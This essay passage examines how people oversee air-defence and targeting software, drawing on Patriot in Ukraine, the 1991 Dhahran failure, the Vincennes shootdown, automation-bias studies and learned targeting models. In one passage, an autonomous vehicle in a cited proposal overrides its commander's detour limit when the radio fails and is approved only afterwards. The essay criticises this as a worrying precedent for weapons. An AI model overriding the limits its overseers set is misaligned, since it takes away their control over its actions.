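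Late warning made some nights worse. A Patriot radar watches a sector of only 90 degrees, so a crew needs to know roughly where a missile is coming from before it appears. American satellites provide that warning by detecting the launch. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026), the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko says that missing or delayed warnings force crews to use more interceptors for each missile. Ukraine received no American launch warnings on 12 and 13 October and only some on the 14th. That could explain failures on those dates, but not a low interception rate from September to November. October had the most interceptions of the three months, with 11, compared with eight in September and seven in November.

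Russia's changes probably reduced Patriot's effectiveness in 2025, but the published data are not good enough to say confidently by how much. By late 2026, shortage was probably the larger problem. An 8 per cent rate does not measure how badly the rules fit.

### How Ukrainian crews changed their firing practice

Ukrainian Patriot crews learned the standard operating procedures in the United States and Germany. According to Texty.org.ua, they have since dropped several of them.

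Standard procedure is to fire at least two interceptors at each ballistic missile, but Ukrainian crews now often fire one. An invented example shows why this can make sense. Suppose a battery has 12 interceptors, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of a hit. Firing two at a missile then stops it 75 per cent of the time.

Two per missile: 6 missiles engaged × 0.75 = 4.5 stopped

One per missile: 12 missiles engaged × 0.5 = 6 stopped

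The crew stops more missiles overall by firing one interceptor at each, as long as there are at least 12 missiles to shoot at, but any particular target then has a 50 per cent chance of protection instead of 75. The 75 per cent figure assumes that the two interceptors hit or miss independently, which is doubtful. If the first misses because the software mispredicted the missile's path, a second launched on the same prediction may well miss too. The second shot therefore adds less protection than calculated, which strengthens the case for firing one.

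Crews have also switched many batteries from automatic to manual control so that Patriot doesn't use interceptors on cheap Shahed drones. Other teams shoot at the drones with machine guns mounted on roofs, pickup trucks and helicopters, and more recently with interceptor drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Брак ракет до Patriot змусив українську ППО перейти на ручний режим* (2026) likewise attributes the move to manual control to the missile shortage. The US Army stopped using the automatic mode because it had killed friendly pilots, whereas the Ukrainians switched because its rules were written for a force with plenty of missiles and would use too many on cheap targets. The drawback in both cases is that a crew on manual has to act within seconds when a ballistic missile appears.

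Batteries now move straight after firing, and units use dummy launchers, which cost about $30,000 each, to draw Russian missiles away from a system worth about $1 billion.

None of this required reprogramming Patriot, and it had limits. On the night of 6 July 2026, Russia fired 23 ballistic missiles as part of a larger attack, and Ukraine stopped none of them.

Ukraine has also tried to reduce the number of missiles Patriot has to intercept by striking their launchers. *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Defence Ministry confirmed hits on several Iskander and S-400 systems in recent months. Destroying a launcher works regardless of how its missiles would have flown, so this approach doesn't depend on anyone updating the interception software.

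### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Most information about how quickly Patriot's makers have updated its software for Ukraine is secret. The 1991 Gulf War is much better documented because Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, investigated one failure in detail. On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery assigned to protect an air base near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

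GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) says Patriot was designed to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The designers expected each battery to run for a few hours and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place for long periods and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army was using the system outside the conditions its designers had assumed, and Iraq had not exploited any weakness in it.

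After the radar first detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next and examines only that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the software confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software misses the object.

The prediction depends on time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one-third never ends in decimals, and the computer had to cut it short. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The error per tick was therefore:

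0.1 ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud at the speed GAO gives, 3,750 miles an hour, covers about 1,676 metres a second:

0.343 × 1,676 ≈ 575 metres

GAO's table gives a gate shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed closer to 2,000 metres a second. On either figure, the Scud was far outside the gate. The table also shows that the system would lose its target after about 20 hours, once the gate had shifted by about 137 metres.

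Skeel spotted a puzzle in this. To follow a missile, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since startup. If both pulse times carry the same proportional error of one in a million, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

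A hurried wartime revision made a harmless rounding error dangerous by stopping the errors from cancelling out. Programmers had modified the software for the Gulf several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a more accurate way of converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the discrepancy grew with every hour of running.

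The Army then had two weeks in which to prevent the disaster.

- *11 February.* The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the range gate shifts by 20 per cent after eight hours.
- *16 February.* The office releases corrected software.
- *21 February.* It warns users that "very long run times" can shift the gate, without saying how long that is.
- *25 February.* The Scud hits the barracks.
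- *26 February.* The corrected software reaches Dhahran.

The correction took five days to write and release, then another ten to reach Dhahran because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport during the war. A faster approval process would have done little to shorten the delivery.

The crew didn't need the new software in order to be safe. Switching Patriot off and on again reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. The Project Office knew that the system lost its target when the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, and the Israeli data gave the rate of drift:

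8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours

Restarting every eight hours would have taken each battery less than five minutes a day, but nobody ordered it. Officials told GAO that they had presumed users would not run the system long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. They had updated the software but kept that original assumption.

The Army was also slow to notice the problem because it collected little data. American commanders had portable recorders but didn't connect them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and without their data the Project Office might not have learned of the drift until after the deaths.

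### Local settings, workarounds, patches and re-approval

These cases involve several ways of changing what a system does, and they differ in how long they take and how much anyone checks.

| Means | Example | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local setting | Ukrainian crews switch Patriot to manual | Minutes | Crews can change only what the designers let them change |
| Crew workaround | Restarting Patriot to reset its clock | 60 to 90 seconds | It works only if someone tells the crews |
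| Emergency patch | The 1991 clock correction | 15 days from data to Dhahran | Little testing, and a change in one place can upset another |
| Full re-approval | The PDB-6 update after the 2003 shootdowns | Three years to its operational test | The threat may change again before it arrives |
| New weapon | The PAC-3 Edge interceptor | Years | Nobody knows yet how well it will work |

The last row goes beyond software. n-tv's *US-Rüstungsfirma entwickelt neue Abfangrakete für Patriot-System* (2026) describes the PAC-3 Edge, a still unproven interceptor that Lockheed Martin is developing to counter new threats such as Russia's modified missiles. Even existing designs take years to arrive. The United States approved a $2.1 billion sale of Patriot missiles to Ukraine in November 2026, but Ukraine should not expect them until a couple of years into the 2030s, according to *US approves $2.1 billion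 Patriot missile sale to Ukraine* (Stone, Shalal and Balmforth, 2026).

A force doesn't have to pick one row. Go back to the attacker who changes profile every 90 days and the defender who needs 60 days for a proper revision. Suppose that crews find a workaround after five days which raises interception from 10 to 30 per cent until the new rules arrive. The average becomes:

(5 × 10 + 55 × 30 + 30 × 60) ÷ 90 ≈ 39 per cent

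That is 12 points better than waiting for the revision. Without the workaround, the defender would have to shorten the revision time from 60 days to about 38 to get the same result. A mediocre workaround that spreads quickly can therefore help as much as a large reform of the approval process.

Workarounds often don't spread. The fix for Dhahran was simple enough that someone in Alabama could have sent it in one sentence. Crews can also be wrong about what works, because each crew sees only a few engagements and air defenders are not good at judging their own results. A force that can't tell whether it hit a missile will struggle to tell whether a new setting helped. In 1991 the Army's Patriot project manager assessed the system as successful against 70 per cent of Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind that assessment did not support it.

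Emergency patches can change parts of a program that crews cannot. Each change to Patriot's software required shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, and the Army made six in about seven months during the Gulf conflict. That is fast, and the incomplete time conversion shows what can go wrong at that speed. A test of a few hours would not have exposed the error, because the drift would still have been small. The Army ran an endurance test only after the failure.

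Full re-approval is the best protection against that kind of mistake, but it is also the slowest way to respond to an enemy. It makes most sense for the parts of a program that an enemy can't influence. For example, an enemy can't change how a computer stores the number 0.1, so a thorough test of it stays valid. An assumption about how missiles dive can become outdated within months, so a force gains more from being able to replace it quickly than from testing it exhaustively once. Few programs separate the two kinds of rule cleanly, which is one practical reason to keep rules about the threat in a separate file.

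### The counter-drone memos of 2026

The Pentagon recently tried to shorten the delay in revising its rules on drones over American bases and infrastructure. Hegseth's memorandum is dated 28 September 2026, and the department released it on 2 October. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a reprint of the department's announcement, lists the memorandum's main provisions.

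- Officials must treat delay in approving a counter-drone system as an operational risk.
- They should reuse earlier approvals and test data when a new request is comparable.
- They can grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if tests support a low or manageable risk.
- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
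- Anyone who denies a request must give reasons in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

Vincent reports that the department also wants to cut the time for security approval from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests.

Hegseth then issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, which requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction was narrow and, according to Vincent, removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal support and coordinate a review before fielding. Legal review remains, but completed reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the legal adviser of the task force, which is pressing for speed. The Pentagon did not explain the change.

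Reusing test data, as the memo allows, saves time without weakening the evidence, provided the new case is similar. Time-limited approvals may be the memo's most useful idea, because someone must check whether the threat is still the one in the tests when they expire.

The rule on safety reviews is less clear, because someone has to judge whether a change, such as a lower speed threshold, is "material". Moving a system from a desert range to a base beside an airport should count as a new use and require a new review. But if only the drones change, the system, configuration and use all stay the same, so that rule does not require a new review.

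The 30-day limit could matter a good deal, depending on how the approvals are arranged. A counter-drone system may need clearance for its radio frequencies, network security, weapons safety and legality. If four offices each take the full 30 days, the wait is 30 days when they work at the same time but 120 when they work one after another, which is longer than the attacker's whole cycle in the invented game. Hegseth's deadlines also start when someone makes a request, so they don't cover the weeks before anyone notices that the drones' behaviour has changed. The task force is supposed to hold shared threat intelligence, which might shorten that stage.

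The memo gives officials more reason to approve requests than to refuse them. An official who refuses a request now has to explain the refusal in writing, and the department counts it as a risk. Safety reviews record the dangers of approving a system, but the memo adds no duty to report approvals that turn out badly. That may be the right correction if officials have been refusing too often, as Hegseth evidently believes. It is riskier over the United States than over a battlefield, because most of the aircraft are civilian. Other agencies share responsibility for that airspace, and in November they signed an agreement whose stated aim is to stop unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

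## What human operators can and cannot correct

When a counter-drone system near an American airport mistakenly labels a small plane as a threat, the people aboard may depend on the operator to catch the mistake. If officials approve such systems on weaker evidence, they rely on operators to catch more mistakes. To catch one, an operator needs a reason to doubt the software, and the time and permission to act on that doubt.

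### Approving, stopping and setting the rules

People can oversee weapon software by approving each shot, watching and stopping any that look wrong, or setting the rules before the fight. Aegis crews may do any of these, depending on the settings their captain chooses.

| Kind of oversight | Information the person needs | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | What the track is doing, and the evidence for and against its label | Enough to check that evidence before the last chance to fire | To refuse or to wait |
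| Stopping a shot (a veto) | Which track the system is about to attack, and why | Enough to notice, understand and react before the weapon hits | To stop the attack without asking anyone |
| Setting the rules beforehand | How enemies, friends and civilians are likely to behave, and how the rules interact | Hours to months | To write the rules and change them when the situation changes |

Requiring an operator's approval differs most from giving the operator a veto when the operator does nothing. Suppose an operator always judges correctly but reacts too late in one case out of five. The enemy fires 100 missiles, and the software also mislabels five friendly aircraft as missiles.

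Approval: 100 × 0.2 = 20 missiles that nobody fires at

Veto: 5 × 0.2 = 1 friendly aircraft attacked

In a war with five missiles and 100 mislabelled friendly aircraft, requiring operators' approval to fire would let one missile through, while relying on their veto would leave 20 of the aircraft under attack. The safer arrangement therefore depends on the mix of missiles and mislabelled aircraft, which a force may not know until the fighting starts.

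Someone who sets the rules beforehand has far more time than an operator but knows nothing about the particular track. Aegis crews can test their doctrine statements against local traffic, but they can't foresee every damaged jet that returns off course without identifying itself. An operator might save that jet if its pilot can reach someone by radio.

### How many seconds a person gets

Suppose a radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, closing at 1,700 metres per second, about the speed of the Scud that hit Dhahran.

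100,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 59 seconds

The operator has much less time to decide than the missile takes to arrive. In an example with invented but plausible figures, the defenders want to hit the missile at least 10 kilometres away, so they can't use the last six seconds of its flight. Their interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and needs 10 seconds to fly that far. The software takes another 10 seconds to form a track and classify it, and the launcher takes five seconds to respond to an order.

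59 − 6 − 10 − 10 − 5 = 28 seconds

If four missiles arrive together, one operator has seven seconds for each. There is also no time for a second attempt. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor has missed, leaving time for a second would mean launching the first before the radar had detected the missile.

A veto can give the operator slightly more time. If the system orders a launch as soon as it has classified the track, the interceptor leaves 15 seconds after detection and meets the missile about 28 seconds later. A crew that can destroy its own interceptor in flight, as Aegis crews can, then has about 33 seconds to change its mind. The extra time helps, but every change of mind wastes an interceptor, which a force as short of them as Ukraine's can't spare.

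Aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles, so crews usually have minutes to identify them. Those minutes don't guarantee a better decision.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Aegis had recorded the flight second by second, so Fogarty could compare the data with what the crew remembered.

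| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A civilian code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height near the time of firing | About 13,000 feet and climbing | Descending; several remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats. Its radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, about seven minutes before the decision to fire.

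The first mistake was attributing a military IFF reply to the airliner. A sailor selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The area his equipment checked for IFF replies did not move with the track, so it stayed over the airport while the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship. The sailor announced a possible F-14, but Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

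The captain, Will Rogers, had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off when the aircraft reached that range. At about 15 miles, a petty officer whose job was to keep the others informed about tracks began calling out that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed on the report without checking the height on the console in front of him. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

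Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have called out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because they contain the system's data and the buttons people pressed, but not what anyone thought they saw. Memory was also unreliable. Fogarty traced one sailor's recollection of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit.

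Other people had part of what they needed to prevent the attack. Aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, sailors read the civilian code and thought the aircraft was a regular passenger flight. Their captain judged it harmless, but the decision to fire was not his. An officer on the *Vincennes* said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The admiral commanding the task force approved the engagement from Bahrain, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had the authority to refuse but no live data to check the report against.

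The equipment made these mistakes easier to make. The large screens that Rogers watched couldn't show the aircraft's height, and the smaller readouts showed its current height but not whether it was rising or falling. The crew's existing instructions also mattered, because they required a sailor to label the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the aircraft would have kept a similar label even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The pilot's main chance to show that the airliner was not a threat was to answer the crew's radio warnings, but he was probably talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the distress frequency.

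Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

Crowe also repeated the crew's error in public. He first announced that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Within weeks, the recordings showed that he was wrong.

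In the Patriot shootdowns, people accepted labels that were wrong. On the *Vincennes* the data were right and people misread them. A human check can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose software wrongly labels 10 of 20,000 friendly flights as hostile, and the crew catches nine of those mistakes. If the crew also misreads one in 5,000 of the other flights, it adds about four new mistakes:

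10 − 9 + 4 = 5

The check halves the number of mistakes. Anyone who counted only the software's errors would think it had removed 90 per cent of them.

### Redesigned displays

The shootdown led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the displays the programme produced and an early test of them.

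The researchers first watched experienced officers work through simulated missions with existing equipment. The officers mixed up track numbers and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some kept their first judgement of a track regardless of what they learned later. The officers matched what they saw to situations they already knew in 87 per cent of the exchanges of information in which they assessed a situation, and built a new explanation to fit the facts in 12 per cent.

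The team chose not to automate the decision. Its displays instead arranged data that the ship already had:

- an arrow showing whether a track was climbing, level or descending
- a side view of the track's path, with the ranges at which the ship and the track could fire at each other
- a list of evidence for and against the current label, with the assumptions needed to believe it
- a timeline of the actions that the ship's orders called for, and when to take them

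The list of evidence seems most useful for correcting an approved rule. An officer who reads "assumes the aircraft is carrying a weapon" can send a friendly aircraft to check.

Eight teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, tested a prototype. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. With the prototype, the teams picked out more of the important tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not towards the end, when those tracks may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. On average, they rated the prototype's usefulness at almost six out of seven.

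These results are encouraging, but they come from a small test of an early version and don't show which display helped. The officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams attacked such aircraft with and without it. A display that helps a crew defend itself sooner could also lead it to shoot at a harmless aircraft sooner. Display design is only part of the problem, and Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a plan to study the displays and training together.

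### Experiments on trust in software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it. She advised against high levels of automation in command centres, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. She recommended leaving repetitive work to computers and keeping people actively involved in decisions. Her advice suits planning an air strike better than responding to a missile attack when the operator has seven seconds to act.

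Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested both tendencies in West Point cadets. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed an online task in which they used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

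In each round, the cadets first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The comparison group came from a study that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with the same task and 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. The group consisted of the 702 participants who had been to university and were 25 or younger. Across the full study, automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

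| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training and knowledge of AI may explain this, though they say the study can't prove it. The cadets may also have been better at the task. The public scored about as well in practice as they would have by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation.

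The last row of the table probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The study seems to have counted some people as rejecting correct advice when their first answer was already right and they had nothing to change. The cadets did about 1,180 of the easier rounds and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The published total is 516, which is far too many to include only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadet.

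The result most relevant to certification is that cadets deferred more to a source described as extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent when they heard that the source was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. In real life it often would be, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" advice was no more likely to be right. Approval could similarly make a crew defer more to software they are using outside its approved conditions, where the tests are weak evidence that it is right.

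The study also cites the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but the official investigation doesn't support the study's claim that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify an aircraft's type. It held accurate data on the airliner's height and IFF code, but military aircraft can use the civilian code too, and Iranian ones had done so. The crew misread data rather than overruling a recommendation.

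### What a survey can't show about combat

The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, which probably protected them. A Patriot operator may see the software's label first and have no picture of the aircraft to compare it with. Hiding the label for a moment could let the operator form an independent opinion too, but only if there were time to spare.

The advice was also wrong far more often than approved software should be. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 2,000 correct labels may therefore be less ready for an error than a cadet who has just seen several.

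The survey took about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. It tested people alone, whereas on the *Vincennes* one man's false report spread through a team. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the software raises no alarm, as could happen with a level-flying cruise missile. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and they faced no penalty for changing an answer. The study is good evidence that people differ in how readily they follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how often a tired crew under attack would do so.

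### Is a veto enough?

Defenders of human-supervised weapons can point out that a veto keeps a person involved without slowing the weapon down. Against a large missile attack, this may be the only workable arrangement. It also matches how commanders already supervise people, since a captain can't approve everything an experienced officer does.

Crist described Rogers's style on the *Vincennes* as "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander objects, and noted that it made him rely even more on his air-defence adviser. Rogers could object until the end, but he never received the information that would have given him a reason to. A veto over software can fail in the same way, as it did with the poorly trained Patriot crews whose control Hawley considered little more than a formality.

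In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose moving most of the oversight to an earlier stage. They start from "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. Definitions of it usually require operators with suitable training and clear information, a way to intervene in time, a well-tested and predictable system, and someone accountable for the system throughout its life. Hepworth and colleagues object mainly to constant supervision, because an enemy can jam the radio link it depends on and waiting for a person gives up the speed that was the reason for automating.

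Under meaningful human command, a commander would tell the machine what to achieve, how much risk to take and when to report back. The machine would choose how to do it within tested limits. Many Western armies say they treat junior officers this way, and call it "mission command". People would remain accountable through the whole chain of command and the unit's procedures, rather than mainly through one operator with a stop button.

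The proposal departs less from existing practice than its name suggests, because three of the four usual parts of meaningful human control don't require anyone to watch each action. Aegis captains already command in advance when they approve doctrine statements. The proposal is right that people can make better decisions with hours to think than with seven seconds. But it also relies more on the rules themselves, since a commander can plan only for situations he or she foresees.

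Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story about a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the radio fails. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier, and the commander approves once the message gets through.

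That is probably the right choice for an ambulance, but it is a worrying precedent for a weapon, because the machine overrode a limit when it couldn't reach a person and got approval only after it had acted. A commander can't usefully approve a missile launch afterwards. For weapons, some limits would have to hold even if the mission fails as a result, and somebody would have to decide in advance which ones.

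Advance command and a veto also correct different mistakes. A commander who learns that airliners use a route can protect every flight on it by keeping the weapon from firing there, while an operator with a veto may save an airliner that has strayed from the route. A force that gives up the veto because it rarely works loses the chance to save that airliner, even in slower engagements where the operator has time to intervene.

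### Who may distrust an approved output

An officer who must approve a shot can formally refuse it, but has to consider how a mistake would be judged afterwards. If the officer follows approved software into a mistake, he or she can cite the certificate, the training and the rules of engagement. An officer who rejects a correct warning may leave the ship to be hit, and can cite only personal judgement in defence.

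In May 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Its crew had not fired, and the Navy reprimanded the captain. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement that emphasized their duty to protect their ships and made clear that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

Before the investigation came out, *Time* reported in *Blaming Men Not Machines* that the blame for Flight 655 had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. The blame had few formal consequences, and nobody lost a career through official punishment. Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on the descent report without checking it, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because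 it had let an airliner fly into a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

Taken together, the *Stark* and *Vincennes* cases gave captains a reason to fire when in doubt, and that reason would exist even without automation bias. Training alone may therefore not produce operators who question the software if their superiors judge a failure to stop a missile more harshly than a mistaken shot. Still, there are good reasons not to punish honest mistakes under fire, and punishing Rogers might have taught other captains to hesitate.

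Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault, not the operator. Hepworth and colleagues would go further and hold the military unit as a whole accountable. This reflects how such decisions are made, but it could leave no individual answerable for a bad rule. Recording which official approved each rule, and for which conditions, would reduce that risk.

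An operator has the best grounds for questioning a label when the unit is working outside the approved conditions, because the certificate doesn't cover that use. But the operator has to know what those conditions are, and few operators will have read the test report.

Crowe thought a captain in battle could not double-check every piece of data. For the *Vincennes*, he suggested only that an air-defence officer should confirm or correct any important report that changes the picture just as the captain is about to fire. A force could apply the same rule to software labels, so that checking them would be part of the job and wouldn't require courage. The adviser on the *Vincennes* had 20 to 30 seconds to check the airliner's height on the console in front of him.

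## What changes when learned models are added to the rules

Armed forces now use learned models to detect objects, rank targets and draft plans, but they still apply written rules and require human approval when using them. The air-defence adviser on the *Vincennes* could have checked the airliner's height, but an officer who doubts a learned model's label usually has no such number to check, because the model may have combined thousands of measurements to produce the label.

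### A mixed system

The American software company Palantir sells a system called MetaConstellation that combines both kinds of software. As Wood and colleagues describe it, learned models find vehicles and buildings in images and search text for places and people. According to Palantir, users can add written rules that send an alert when the results meet certain conditions. An invented rule might be:

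IF a model gives an object a score of at least 80 out of 100 for being a rocket launcher
AND the object is inside the area of operations
AND nothing on the no-strike list is within 500 metres
THEN send it to the targeting officer

The first line depends on a learned model, and the third depends on a database that people must keep up to date. The officer then approves or refuses the attack.

The 80 is a written threshold, and changing it can have a large effect even if the model stays the same. Suppose the images contain 100 launchers and thousands of farm lorries. With the threshold at 80, the system flags 85 launchers and 20 lorries for the officer. At 60, it flags 95 launchers and 400 lorries. Tests of the system at 80 would therefore be poor evidence of how it performs at 60.

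One model's output can also become another's input. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes military AI as a set of overlapping algorithms rather than a single programme. If the first model mislabels a lorry as a launcher, a second may rank it and a third may draft a plan to destroy it without correcting the label.

### Rules and learned models compared

| | Written rule | Learned model |
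|---|---|---|
| Can people read the assumption? | Yes, as a condition or a value | Not directly, because it lies in the training data and in the model's many internal numbers |
| Can testers test it? | They can cover every combination of a few conditions | They can only sample the possible inputs |
| Who can change it? | Crews or staff change settings, and programmers change the rest | Developers retrain it, while users can often change only the cut-off |
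| How does it fail on new cases? | It misses whatever its conditions don't cover | It may cope, or give a wrong label with a high score |
| How quickly can people update it? | They can edit a line in minutes, then must test it | They need labelled examples, retraining and wider tests |

A learned model can pick up the same assumption as the invented missile rule, with its threshold of 200 metres per second. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 recordings of missiles, all faster than the threshold, and 9,000 recordings of aircraft, of which 2,000 are slower. Every slow track in the data is an aircraft, so a model that labels all slow tracks as aircraft makes no mistakes on them. The model may therefore behave as if it had the threshold, even though nobody wrote it into the software.

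A tester could discover this by feeding in tracks that differ only in speed, but it is hard to know what to vary. The written rule has 16 combinations of conditions, while even a black-and-white image 100 pixels wide and 100 high has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

The learned model might still do better than the rule against a slow missile. If the missile's path and radar reflection resemble those of known missiles, the model may label it correctly, whereas the rule never would. It is hard to know in advance whether the model will do so.

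Updating a learned model can take longer than updating a rule. A rule's author can lower the threshold to 180 after reading one intelligence report, but developers retraining a model need recordings of the new missile, and the enemy may have fired only a few dozen. Retraining can also change how the model labels unrelated tracks, so testers have to repeat more tests than after a one-line edit to a rule. Learned models work better when there are many examples and the change is hard to put into words, such as a new style of camouflage.

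### Assumptions in Maven's data and labels

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for using learned models in targeting. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for its first training sets, according to an online encyclopedia's article on *Project Maven*. Each label records a person's judgement, and the list of permitted labels limits what the model can identify. For example, a model trained only with the label "truck" can't identify that a truck is delivering bread.

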